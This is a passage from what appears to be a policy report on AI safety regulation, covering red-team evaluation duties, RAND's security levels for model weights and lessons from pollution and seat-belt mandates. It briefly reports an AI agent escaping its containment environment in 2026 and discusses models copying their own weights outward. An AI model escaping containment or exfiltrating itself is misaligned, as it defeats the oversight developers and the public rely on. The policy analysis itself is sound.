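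Developers have been moving towards stricter isolation, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. But isolation can make a test less realistic, because testers have to build imitation websites and services to learn how an agent would behave online. If the imitation is poor, the agent may fail at tasks it could manage on the real internet, or work out that it is in a test. The Code therefore calls for evidence that results apply outside the test, such as a record of how the test environment differs from the real world. Accepting some loss of realism seems right when testing dangerous abilities, since testers can improve an unrealistic test later but can't undo an attack on a real company.

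### Whether a loose duty is worth having

A loosely worded duty can still lead to useful work. Without one, a developer can cut its testing budget when a rival is about to release a model. Signatories to the Code commit to providing qualified staff, enough computing power and, in most cases, outside evaluators. They must give the AI Office all results needed to understand the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For models already on the market, they promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Because the duty refers to the state of the art instead of a particular protocol, it is less likely than a detailed rule to keep an old method in use.

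A developer can make its model look safer by testing it less. Suppose one company gives experts 20 days with an unguarded model, and they find five serious faults. Another gives a junior team two days with the finished product, and they find none. Both companies have conducted and documented adversarial testing, but a regulator who only counts faults will prefer the second. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) found that AI red teams often lack the explicit accountability customary in cybersecurity, where testers and the organizations they test agree in advance on goals, rules and reporting.

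The objection is strongest against a bare duty to test, such as Article 55's without the Code. A shallow test would probably breach the Code's standards for time, access and rigour, but an inspector can't identify the breach without knowing how the developer tested. Lawmakers could require every report to state the testers' instructions, hours, access and number of attempts, without prescribing any of them. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions in particular, because nobody can interpret the results without them.

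Regulators could also test red teams on known faults, as they could test human reviewers. Researchers can train models to have such faults, and the Code already lists these "model organisms" among its evaluation methods. An agency could give one to a red team and count how many of the planted faults the team found. If the team found only 4 out of 20, the agency would have good reason to discount its clean reports on other models. A team that found 18 would deserve more trust, though planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

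## Do required security controls for model weights work?

A company cannot cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password. The thief's copy works as well as the original and runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer can't add safeguards to it, correct its faults or cut off its users. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

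A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy a thief at least 150 million words of output. Detecting a theft helps only if the developer can stop the copying before it finishes, because the loss is permanent after that.

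### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Outlook in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Achievable with ordinary commercial products |
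| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys, monitoring of every copy of the weights | Achievable by applying industry best practice everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive actions | Known methods, though experts disagreed on details |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Partly dependent on technology that was not ready |
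| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence | "Currently not possible" |

The levels are based on expert judgment, because nobody has staged attacks on developers at each level to see which succeed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about defence against states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

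RAND also identified 38 ways someone might steal weights, and warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. This supports requiring many controls, but a long list can distract a security team from its own organisation's weaknesses. RAND therefore described its lists as information for security teams rather than a compliance regime.

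### Three ways to write the duty

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" appropriate to the model's risks. It named no specific controls, so developers would have been free to adopt better ones. Under the bill, those risks included "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded attackers who often work for governments. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would have been difficult for courts to judge, because the developer could argue that no reasonable defence would have stopped it, and RAND's conclusion about SL5 would have supported that argument.

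The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights, went to the other extreme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set conditions for companies that wanted a standing authorisation to install such chips in data centres abroad. The data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited assessor had to certify this every year. Companies had to store controlled weights on devices no other organisation used. The core rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The conditions contained no general clause allowing equivalent methods.

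One of the more inventive conditions applied to any interface through which the weights could leave in six months or less. The company had to restrict that interface to narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering users' questions. If the weights fill two terabytes, this would cover any interface that could send out more than about 127 kilobytes a second, since six months is about 15.8 million seconds. Because the rule set the limit in months instead of bytes, it would have adjusted automatically as models grew. But RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits only months before. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

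This disagreement was never resolved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department objected to the rule's policies as a whole, calling them "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. The department formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, and also removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

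The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists specific security measures but lets developers substitute others. Each developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer then applies the listed measures, each of which is tied to an objective. For instance, it keeps a secure register of the devices that hold the weights, to account for every copy, and encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security to prevent unauthorised access. A developer that replaces a measure must achieve the same objective and justify the change in its report to the EU's AI Office.

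This equivalence clause greatly reduces the risk of lock-in. The weakness is in the goal, since a developer could decide that it does not expect a state to attack and build its defences accordingly. The AI Office could challenge that decision, because the Code requires the developer's security to keep the risk of theft acceptable. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

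| | SB 1047 | Diffusion rule | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which attackers matter? | The legislature, in general terms | The operator, through a threat analysis, on top of fixed requirements | The developer, subject to a minimum |
| How specific are the controls? | "Reasonable" and appropriate to the risk | Named standards, devices and building features | Listed measures with stated objectives |
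| Can a firm use other methods? | Yes, if they are reasonable | No general allowance | Yes, if they meet the same objective |
| Who checks from outside? | An auditor, every year | An accredited assessor, every year | An independent reviewer, if the developer lacks the expertise |
| What happened to it? | Vetoed in 2024 | Never enforced, rescinded in 2026 | In use |

### What outsiders know about developers' security

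Much of the public information comes from developers. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for certain actions and early limits on the flow of outgoing data. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3, though Anthropic's standard excluded some of the insiders SL3 is meant to stop.

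Outside estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no developer had stated its level publicly. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, developers' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing research, which suggests that the most disruptive measures will come last.

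A lack of reported thefts would not show that the controls work. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer could therefore lose its weights and still believe that its defences had held. In OpenAI's containment failures in July and September 2026, an AI agent got out of an environment that was supposed to hold it. Neither failure involved a reported theft of weights, but both are a warning because the Code requires developers to guard against models that copy their own weights to outside computers.

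Developers have a good reason not to publish the details of their security, since attackers could use them. A regulator could still provide independent evidence by hiring a skilled team to attempt a theft under controlled conditions, then publishing only the level of attacker the team imitated and whether it succeeded. The Code calls for developers to test their own defences frequently, but it requires regular outside reviews only if a developer's internal expertise is inadequate, which developers may be slow to recognise.

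### The rise and fall of compulsory password changes

Security rules have frozen a weak method before. For decades, many organisations made their staff choose a new password every few months. The U.S. Department of Defense set out the reasoning in its *Password Management Guideline* (1985), which calculated the chance that an attacker would guess a password before it expired:

P = (L × R) / S

Here *L* is the password's lifetime, *R* is the number of guesses per day and *S* is the number of possible passwords. If an attacker makes 1,000 guesses a day at one of a billion equally likely passwords, the chance of success over a year is 0.037%. Changing the password every 90 days barely reduces this risk. The chance of guessing each password falls to 0.009%, but the attacker can start guessing the next one after each change, so the total chance over four 90-day periods is about 0.036%.

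The other purpose of making passwords expire was to lock out someone who had already stolen one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 old accounts from a university that had required a new password every three months. People tended to make small, predictable changes. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an old password could guess the new one in fewer than five attempts. The researchers could study only accounts where they had cracked an earlier password, so the sample probably contained more weak passwords than usual. But in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (2015), Chiasson and van Oorschot also concluded from a mathematical analysis that the benefit was "relatively minor at best".

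The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to encourage regular password changes. In 2017 it advised organisations not to require them unless there was evidence that someone had compromised a password. In 2025 it prohibited organisations that follow its identity guidelines from requiring regular changes.

Other rules took longer to change. NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which FedRAMP and the diffusion rule's conditions rely, kept a control on password lifetimes until September 2020. In 2025, eight years after NIST's reversal, the payment card industry's security standard still called for password changes every 90 days in some cases, and the mandatory standards for the North American power grid called for them at least every 15 months. Both had narrowed the requirement to accounts protected only by a password, and the card standard offered an alternative, so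 both partly reflected the evidence.

Some of the controls for model weights would also be harder to abandon than a password rule, because they involve buildings, chips and isolated networks. The EU Code asks for "strong password enforcement" and avoids the error of requiring regular changes. Its rule for admitting devices to a network is riskier because it names a particular technical standard, 802.1X. The Code's equivalence clause would let a developer replace that standard, though, and most of the old password rules did not allow such substitutions.

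### Controls that are ready and controls that are not

Hardware security keys are among the controls with good evidence from real use. A key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message had stopped 76% of targeted attacks on its users' accounts, while no user who relied only on security keys had fallen victim to targeted phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their login details). Google sells such keys, but its finding is consistent with their design, since they don't work on fake login pages. A law could require phishing-resistant login without specifying keys, so that companies could adopt better methods later.

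Encrypting stored weights, logging access and keeping a register of copies are also mature. So is limiting how many people can reach the weights, though experts disagree on the number. Some told RAND that weights could not be secure unless developers limited access to a few tens of people at most, while others said this was unnecessary or impractical. A legislature that wrote "no more than 30 people" into law would be taking a side with little evidence. The Code instead calls for limiting the number and reviewing permissions at least every six months.

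Defence against states depends on methods that are much less settled. One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights even while a processor is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, but RAND said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. The Code listed it a year later, qualified by "as appropriate".

Isolation is even harder. An SL5 developer would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needed them to serve customers. That exception covers the developer's main business, because millions of people use these models over the internet. RAND called for research on specialised hardware that could let a model answer questions without exposing its weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been prototyping a standard that companies could adopt.

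Legislators can reasonably require the mature controls now, if only to bind careless newcomers. Requiring SL5 would be technology forcing, and it would also affect how companies build data centres and whom they employ. For now, governments could do more by funding research and sharing what their intelligence agencies know about attackers. RAND expected developers would probably need such help to reach SL5.

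### Protecting a lead of a few months

The value of securing a model also depends on what people can legally download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. If the three-month gap holds, someone who steals a closed model on the day of its release gains roughly a three-month advantage over someone who waits for a comparable model to download.

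A three-month delay can still matter if a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, because companies can use that time to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model. The delay is much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix in a few months, such as help with making a biological weapon. Weight security then postpones the problem only briefly, and whether someone publishes a comparable model matters far more.

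Raschka compared only released models, so his figure understates the lead of unreleased ones. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who steals it at the start gains a lead of about seven months. The gap in particular dangerous skills may also be larger than the gap in benchmark scores. Makers of downloadable models might improve them faster if they could study stolen weights, so good security may help preserve the gap that makes security worthwhile.

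The EU Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of one that people can already download. This spares developers from guarding a model that offers a thief nothing new. But the Code does not say which capabilities count, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at chemistry or hacking. A safer exemption would require the downloadable model to be at least as capable in every area that could cause serious harm.

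The gap between closed and open models could also change faster than developers can build defences. RAND warned that some of the measures for SL5 might take years, and nobody knows how far ahead the best closed models will be by then. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their known frontier models, but they could stop at any time. The strongest closed models would then be worth stealing for much longer.

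## Whether environmental technology standards slowed or spurred innovation

AI laws are too new to show whether firms keep improving a safety method once the law requires it. But governments began requiring particular kinds of pollution control in the 1970s, and economists have since studied the patents, costs and equipment that followed.

Studies of how environmental technology standards affected innovation seem to conflict, partly because "innovation" has several meanings. A standard may lead engineers to invent better equipment, or only lead firms to install what already exists. It may make equipment cheaper without making it cleaner. It can also draw researchers from one method to another.

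### Limits based on a reference technology

A best available technology standard is a limit based on what the best proven and affordable equipment in an industry can achieve. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 uses such standards. The EPA might choose a model treatment system for paper mills, then limit discharges to the level a mill with that system could achieve.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to base its limits for major new sources of air pollution on the best "adequately demonstrated" technology. In 1977 Congress added a review of each large new plant and required its owner to use the "best available control technology". Popp (2001) explains in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that owners could at first reject a cleaner option because of its cost, its energy use or its effect on local jobs. From 1987 the EPA required them to use the most stringent control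 available unless it was technically or economically infeasible.

Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, officials, companies and environmental groups draw up a reference document for each industry, describing the best available techniques and the range of emissions that plants achieve with them. The European Commission revises these documents from time to time. National authorities must set limits that keep each plant's emissions from exceeding the range, but they may not prescribe a technique. They may set a looser limit where the cost of meeting the range would be disproportionate to the benefit.

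A firm can legally use any method that meets the limit, but the reference technology is the safest choice. The regulator has already accepted that it can meet the limit, while a firm that tries something new breaks the law if the new method falls short. Some limits leave almost no alternative. *Technological Advance in Cooling Systems at U.S. Power Plants* (Bellas, Finney and Lange, 2011) notes that the Clean Water Act "essentially mandated" recirculating cooling systems at most new power plants.

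### The scrubber rule and its replacement

Most scrubbers use wet limestone, which reacts with the sulphur dioxide in the exhaust. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that engineers built the first commercial scrubbers in Britain in 1926, but American power plants had only three in 1971. Three sets of federal rules then shaped the American market.

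| Rule | Power plants covered | What they had to do | Was low-sulphur coal enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | New plants | Emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu (a unit of heat) | Yes |
| 1979 standard, under the 1977 amendments | Plants begun after 18 September 1978 | Stay below 1.2 pounds and remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide, or stay below 0.6 pounds and remove 70% | No |
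| 1990 amendments | About 260 of the dirtiest units from 1995; more than 2,000 from 2000 | Hold a permit for every ton emitted | Yes |

The 1979 standard was formally a limit, but it left new coal plants little choice but to install scrubbers because they had to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide however clean their coal was. For example, a plant burning coal that gave off 8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu could comply by removing 90% and emitting 0.8 pounds. A plant whose coal gave off only 0.7 pounds would have polluted less than that without a scrubber, but it still had to remove 70%.

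The 1990 amendments repealed the percentage requirement and introduced tradable permits, which let plant owners profit from better scrubbers. If a plant's coal gives off 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, a scrubber that removes 95% instead of 90% prevents another 5,000 tons of emissions. The owner gained nothing from this under the 1979 standard, but with trading could sell 5,000 permits, worth $500,000 a year at $100 each.

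Early forecasts put the allowance price at $250 to $350, which would have made the improvement about three times as valuable. But railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal much cheaper to ship. Switching fuels accounted for about 55% of the reductions in 1995, and scrubbers for the rest. Trading cost less than conventional regulation, but Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that it saved less than economists expected, partly because some plants still chose expensive scrubbers.

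### Invention, cost and performance

Taylor and her co-authors counted American patents relevant to sulphur dioxide control. Inventors filed no more than about four a year before national standards arrived in 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards. In the longest series of patents, changes in the law accounted for 39% of the variation from year to year, and public research spending for 4%. Inventors also responded to laws they expected. Patents peaked in 1988, when many people in the industry anticipated an acid rain law that Congress did not pass until 1990.

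Emissions trading did not produce another lasting surge in invention. Popp found that patents had peaked before trading began. Margaret Taylor later studied two trading schemes, one for sulphur dioxide and one for nitrogen oxides, according to Berkeley Lab, where she worked. Legal Planet (2012) quoted her finding that invention fell from peaks before trading to lows a few years after it began.

The studies of cost disagree more. Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, used data on the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at American coal plants and found no significant progress in the technology, though individual units became cheaper to run as they aged. Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation*, compared scrubbers installed under different laws using a hedonic model, which estimates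 how much of a price difference comes from features such as size. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run, but this seemed to be a single drop rather than the start of a steady decline.

Taylor and colleagues found large savings much earlier. The capital cost of a new scrubber for a standard plant halved over about 20 years, mostly before 1990. They also examined 88 plants that had run wet limestone scrubbers for at least 12 years. Each time the total amount of electricity generated with such scrubbers doubled, the cost of running and maintaining them fell to 83% of its previous level. After *n* doublings, the cost was therefore:

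C = C₀ × 0.83ⁿ

Four doublings would cut it by just over half. Much of this came from experience. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that staff sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities later hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators.

Popp's study, which he published in a journal in 2003, is the most direct test of whether new inventions improved scrubbers. He matched patents with 180 scrubbers that came into service between 1973 and 1997. For each year, he added up earlier patents to estimate the stock of knowledge available to engineers. A patent that was *s* years old received the weight:

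e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

The first part shrinks as a patent becomes outdated, and the second grows as knowledge of the patent spreads, so a patent has its greatest effect after four years. Popp then tested whether scrubbers removed more sulphur or cost less to run when the stock was larger, controlling for the coal each plant used and the rules it faced.

Patents from before 1990 made almost no difference to how much sulphur a scrubber removed. In the 1990s, each new patent raised removal by 0.024 percentage points after four years, so a typical year's 66 patents raised it by about 1.6 points. But the earlier patents did reduce costs. On average, each saved a plant about $4,100 a year after four years, compared with about $6,400 for a patent from the 1990s. An average scrubber cost $3.05 million a year to run.

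Popp asked whether the earlier research had wasted resources on cutting firms' costs without cleaning the air. His figures suggest that it had not. He estimated that a typical patent from before 1990 saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, while firms spent about $1.5 million on research for each patent granted in the United States.

### Why the scrubber studies disagree

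Taylor and colleagues credit regulation with more innovation than Popp or Lange and Bellas do, partly because they compare it with the years before 1970, when almost nobody had to control sulphur. The others compare one kind of regulation with another. The rules of the 1970s could have created the scrubber industry and still given it little reason to exceed 90% removal.

The researchers also measured performance differently. Popp looked at the scrubbers American plants installed, which often performed worse than the best that manufacturers could supply. Taylor and colleagues report that the best wet scrubbers could already remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989. Only 17% of new scrubbers under the 1979 standard removed more than 90%, while 73% of those Popp assigned to the 1990 law removed at least 95%. Part of this increase probably came from utilities buying technology that already existed.

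Popp tried to rule this out by assuming that patents took 17 years to have their greatest effect, and the old patents still appeared to have almost no effect on removal. But his 1990s group contained only 26 scrubbers. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to firms whose equipment removed at least 90%, so trading was not its only incentive for high removal.

Bellas analysed the costs of scrubbers that plants had built, while Taylor and colleagues took their capital costs from five engineering studies, adjusted to describe the same 500-megawatt plant. Engineering estimates make equipment from different years easier to compare, but they can miss costs that arise at a real site. The two studies agree that plants became cheaper to run with experience, but disagree about whether newer designs were better. According to Popp, *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues,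 2000) reached a conclusion between the two, attributing about a fifth of the change in the cost of cutting an extra ton between 1985 and 1995 to technological change.

Foreign rules may have contributed to the improvements, which complicates the comparison. German plants adopted scrubbers very rapidly, and American manufacturers sold to them when demand at home was weak. In a separate study of nitrogen oxide controls, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's rules but built on earlier foreign patents.

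Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that emissions trading began when scrubbers were already mature, which left less to invent. A trading scheme might spur more innovation in a younger technology. Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, found that the European carbon market increased research spending and low-carbon patents among the British firms it covered, while earlier trading schemes had mainly spread existing equipment.

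The 1979 standard kept engineers working on scrubbers, so the scrubber record does not support the claim that a mandate stops innovation. It does support the narrower criticism that the standard gave American customers a reason to want cheaper scrubbers but almost no reason to want cleaner ones.

The standard also changed which methods researchers pursued. Patents on ways to clean sulphur out of coal before burning it grew quickly in the early 1970s, then dropped sharply after 1979, because cleaned coal could no longer satisfy the rules for new plants. They did not recover after 1990, when the law again allowed plants to comply by using cleaned coal. Cheap low-sulphur coal may partly explain this, but the episode is consistent with lock-in. Emissions trading also redirected research. Engineers had developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers, partly because they hoped Congress would require them at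 older plants, and the 1990 law removed most of that expected market.

### Insulation, chlorine and cars

A standard may also fail to change what firms install. In *Dynamic Incentives of Environmental Regulations* (1995), Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied insulation in new American homes between 1979 and 1988. Builders chose more efficient insulation when energy prices rose, and they responded about three times as strongly to an equal percentage change in the cost of the insulation. State building codes had no discernible effect, perhaps because many required no more than builders already did, or because the data did not capture differences in how well the codes worked.

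Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, found that rules can help a cleaner method spread without leading plants to convert to it. Chlorine makers pass an electric current through salt water, using mercury, diaphragm or membrane cells. Membrane cells are the cleanest, and their share of American capacity rose from less than 1% in 1975 to 20% in 2001. The study followed 51 plants over roughly this period, using a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a plant will convert or close in a given year.

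Direct regulation of chlorine plants had no statistically significant effect on conversion. Rules on products that used chlorine reduced demand and led plants with older cells to close. Only eight of the 51 plants converted, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also could not test whether regulation influenced the builders of new plants, since nobody can observe the firms that considered entering the industry and decided against it.

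The strongest example of a law producing better technology comes from cars. In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and set a similar target for nitrogen oxides in the 1976 model year. No car on sale could meet these limits. Congress set them to force manufacturers to develop new technology, an approach called technology forcing.

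Engineers had experimented with catalysts for car exhaust since the 1950s, but drivers had little reason to pay for them because most of the benefit went to other people. By 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. The law limited emissions but did not name this device, and Honda met the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter.

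Technology forcing worked in this case only with adjustments. Carmakers argued that they could not meet the deadline, and the EPA, after a court told it to reconsider, granted a one-year delay in 1973 with weaker interim limits. Congress later postponed the full limits to the early 1980s and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. The EPA also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. Nobody can know what carmakers would have done without the law, but the size and timing of the change make it hard to believe that they would have acted as quickly on their own.

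### Stricter rules for new plants

Congress applied its first scrubber rules only to new power plants because it expected adding equipment to old ones to be expensive. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) examines this kind of rule, which treats plants differently according to their age. Such a rule makes an old plant more valuable to its owner, because a new plant built to replace it would need a scrubber.

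Taylor and colleagues report that utilities relied on existing plants after 1979 instead of building new ones, so scrubber makers sold less than they had expected. A major upgrade could also cause an old plant to be legally classed as new, which gave owners a reason to put off improvements. The rule for new plants thus delayed the adoption of clean equipment and reduced the sales that were supposed to reward its inventors. The 1990 law removed much of this distortion by covering old and new plants together. Bellas and Lange (2004) point out in *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation* that the law also increased the number of possible customers for scrubbers.

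An AI law that covered only models trained after a certain date could have a similar effect, because a developer might keep updating an exempt model instead of training a new one. The effect would probably be smaller, since commercial models stay in use for months or a few years, while power plants run for decades. The EU limited this problem in its marking rules by giving older systems only four extra months to comply.

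### What carries over to AI safety

All the successful cases depended on measurement. An inspector can compare the amount of sulphur dioxide entering a scrubber with the amount leaving it. A manufacturer can therefore prove that a new model removes 95%, a regulator can tighten the limit, and a utility can sell the permits it no longer needs. Nobody knows how much harm most AI safeguards prevent, so firms would improve whatever inspectors could check.

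Popp's finding is more worrying for AI than it was for power plants. Before 1990, scrubber inventors mainly lowered the cost of compliance, but the public still benefited because each scrubber removed a known share of the sulphur. If AI developers lowered the cost of passing a safety test that missed most hazards, the public would gain little.

The results of a few AI safety techniques can be measured somewhat as emissions can. Inspectors could measure how many seconds a developer takes to stop a model, how often a watermark survives ordinary editing, or how many planted faults a red team finds. A law could set a target for any of these and tighten it over time, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for pollution standards, though better scores would not guarantee less harm.

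AI safety techniques can also face attackers who adapt, a problem scrubbers did not have. A scrubber that removed 90% of sulphur in 1980 could do the same in 1990 if staff maintained it. People who want to remove watermarks or steal model weights learn from each new defence, so experience with a required technique helps attackers as well as engineers. Costs may fall as they did for scrubbers while protection gets worse.

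It also matters who the inventors are. Popp mentions a possible "ratchet effect", though he does not test for it. If regulators tighten a standard whenever better equipment appears, regulated firms have a reason not to develop any. This was less of a problem for scrubbers because independent manufacturers, whose number in the United States grew from one to 16 during the 1970s, profited from stricter rules. AI developers, however, build many of their own safeguards. A developer that learned to stop its models in five seconds might hesitate to publicise this, unless it expected a stricter rule to hurt its rivals more.

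Governments could spread knowledge about AI safety the way the EPA spread knowledge about scrubbers. From 1973 the EPA funded a regular conference where utilities, manufacturers and researchers compared problems. At first, only 20% of the co-authorship links in the conference's papers were between different types of organisation, but this share rose substantially after 1979. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed considered the conference essential. AI developers would have to keep some security details secret, but they could share much of what they learn from shutdown drills and failed tests.

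The history of scrubbers also weakens the argument for waiting until methods mature. Scrubbers existed for more than 40 years before many American utilities adopted them, and public research spending alone did little to change that. Similarly, OpenAI developed a text watermark but has not released it. Other safeguards that customers have little reason to pay for may also stay immature until companies are required to use them.

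But a law that creates demand for one method can still reduce demand for another, as the 1979 standard did for coal cleaning. That loss was probably small, because commercial coal cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur, and everyone could measure how much it removed. Legislators who require marks on AI-generated images draw money away from cameras that sign real photographs, and they have no comparable figures for judging which method deserves the investment.

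## Safety devices that the law required and later withdrew

Scrubbers did remove sulphur, whatever their effect on invention, but American vehicle law has required some devices that broke down in use or annoyed drivers so much that Congress or the courts cancelled the requirement. What officials knew about each device beforehand helps explain why some mandates lasted and others did not.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards. Under a 1966 act, a standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. Anyone it adversely affects can challenge it in court.

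### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts. NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a reminder light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute. Nearly all chose the reminder, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Drivers silenced it by tucking the fastened belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

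When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required ignition interlocks in new cars as a stopgap from 15 August 1973. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand. It compared belt use in rental cars fitted with different devices. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no device, about 50% in cars with a buzzer, and 56% in cars with both a buzzer and an interlock. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the device if it were in their own car.

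On the road, the interlock did much better than this trial had suggested. L. S. Robertson organised observations at 138 sites and found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. A NHTSA survey in 19 cities found 67% and 28%. The trial probably made the buzzer look too good, because people are less likely to tamper with a hired car than with their own.

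But the trial had also shown early signs of the resistance that followed. Many owners disconnected the interlock, and belt use fell back over time. Others wrote to Congress, and the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. Congress banned the requirement on 27 October 1974, a little over 14 months after it took effect, and NHTSA deleted it from the standard two days later.

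Congress also stopped NHTSA from requiring continuous buzzers, so the agency instead required a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers then watched drivers leave a car-hire terminal at Phoenix airport. Of those with the new reminder, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. The new reminder therefore had no measurable effect, whereas the device it replaced had roughly doubled belt use. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the four to eight seconds, but the rule was still in force in 2004.

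Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49, §30124*, a safety standard still may not require a seat belt interlock. Critics of AI mandates worry that a premature rule will lock in a poor method. Here the rule lasted 14 months, but Congress's reaction to it has kept the regulator from requiring interlocks for more than half a century.

Laws that require people to approve an AI agent's actions could meet similar resistance. In the agent incidents described earlier, many users had already turned on automatic approval to avoid the prompts. A trial with volunteers who cannot turn the prompts off would miss this resistance, much as the test with hired cars did.

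### Automatic belts

After the interlock, NHTSA returned to passive restraints. A 1984 decision phased them in from the 1987 models and made them compulsory for all 1990 models. Carmakers could choose the type, and most began with automatic seat belts, which had been available in some cars since 1975.

In the most popular design of automatic seat belt, a motor pulled the shoulder belt along a track above the door. People still had to fasten the lap belt by hand, and anyone who forgot could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Most surveys found that more people wore belts in these cars. But the belts were cumbersome and often unreliable, and carmakers had trouble making them as safe as ordinary lap and shoulder belts.

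Within a few years, most new cars had ordinary belts and a driver's airbag instead. Airbags already qualified as automatic protection, so carmakers could drop the motorised belt without a rule change. If the 1984 decision had specified automatic belts, the switch would have needed a new regulation.

### Truck antilock brakes in the 1970s

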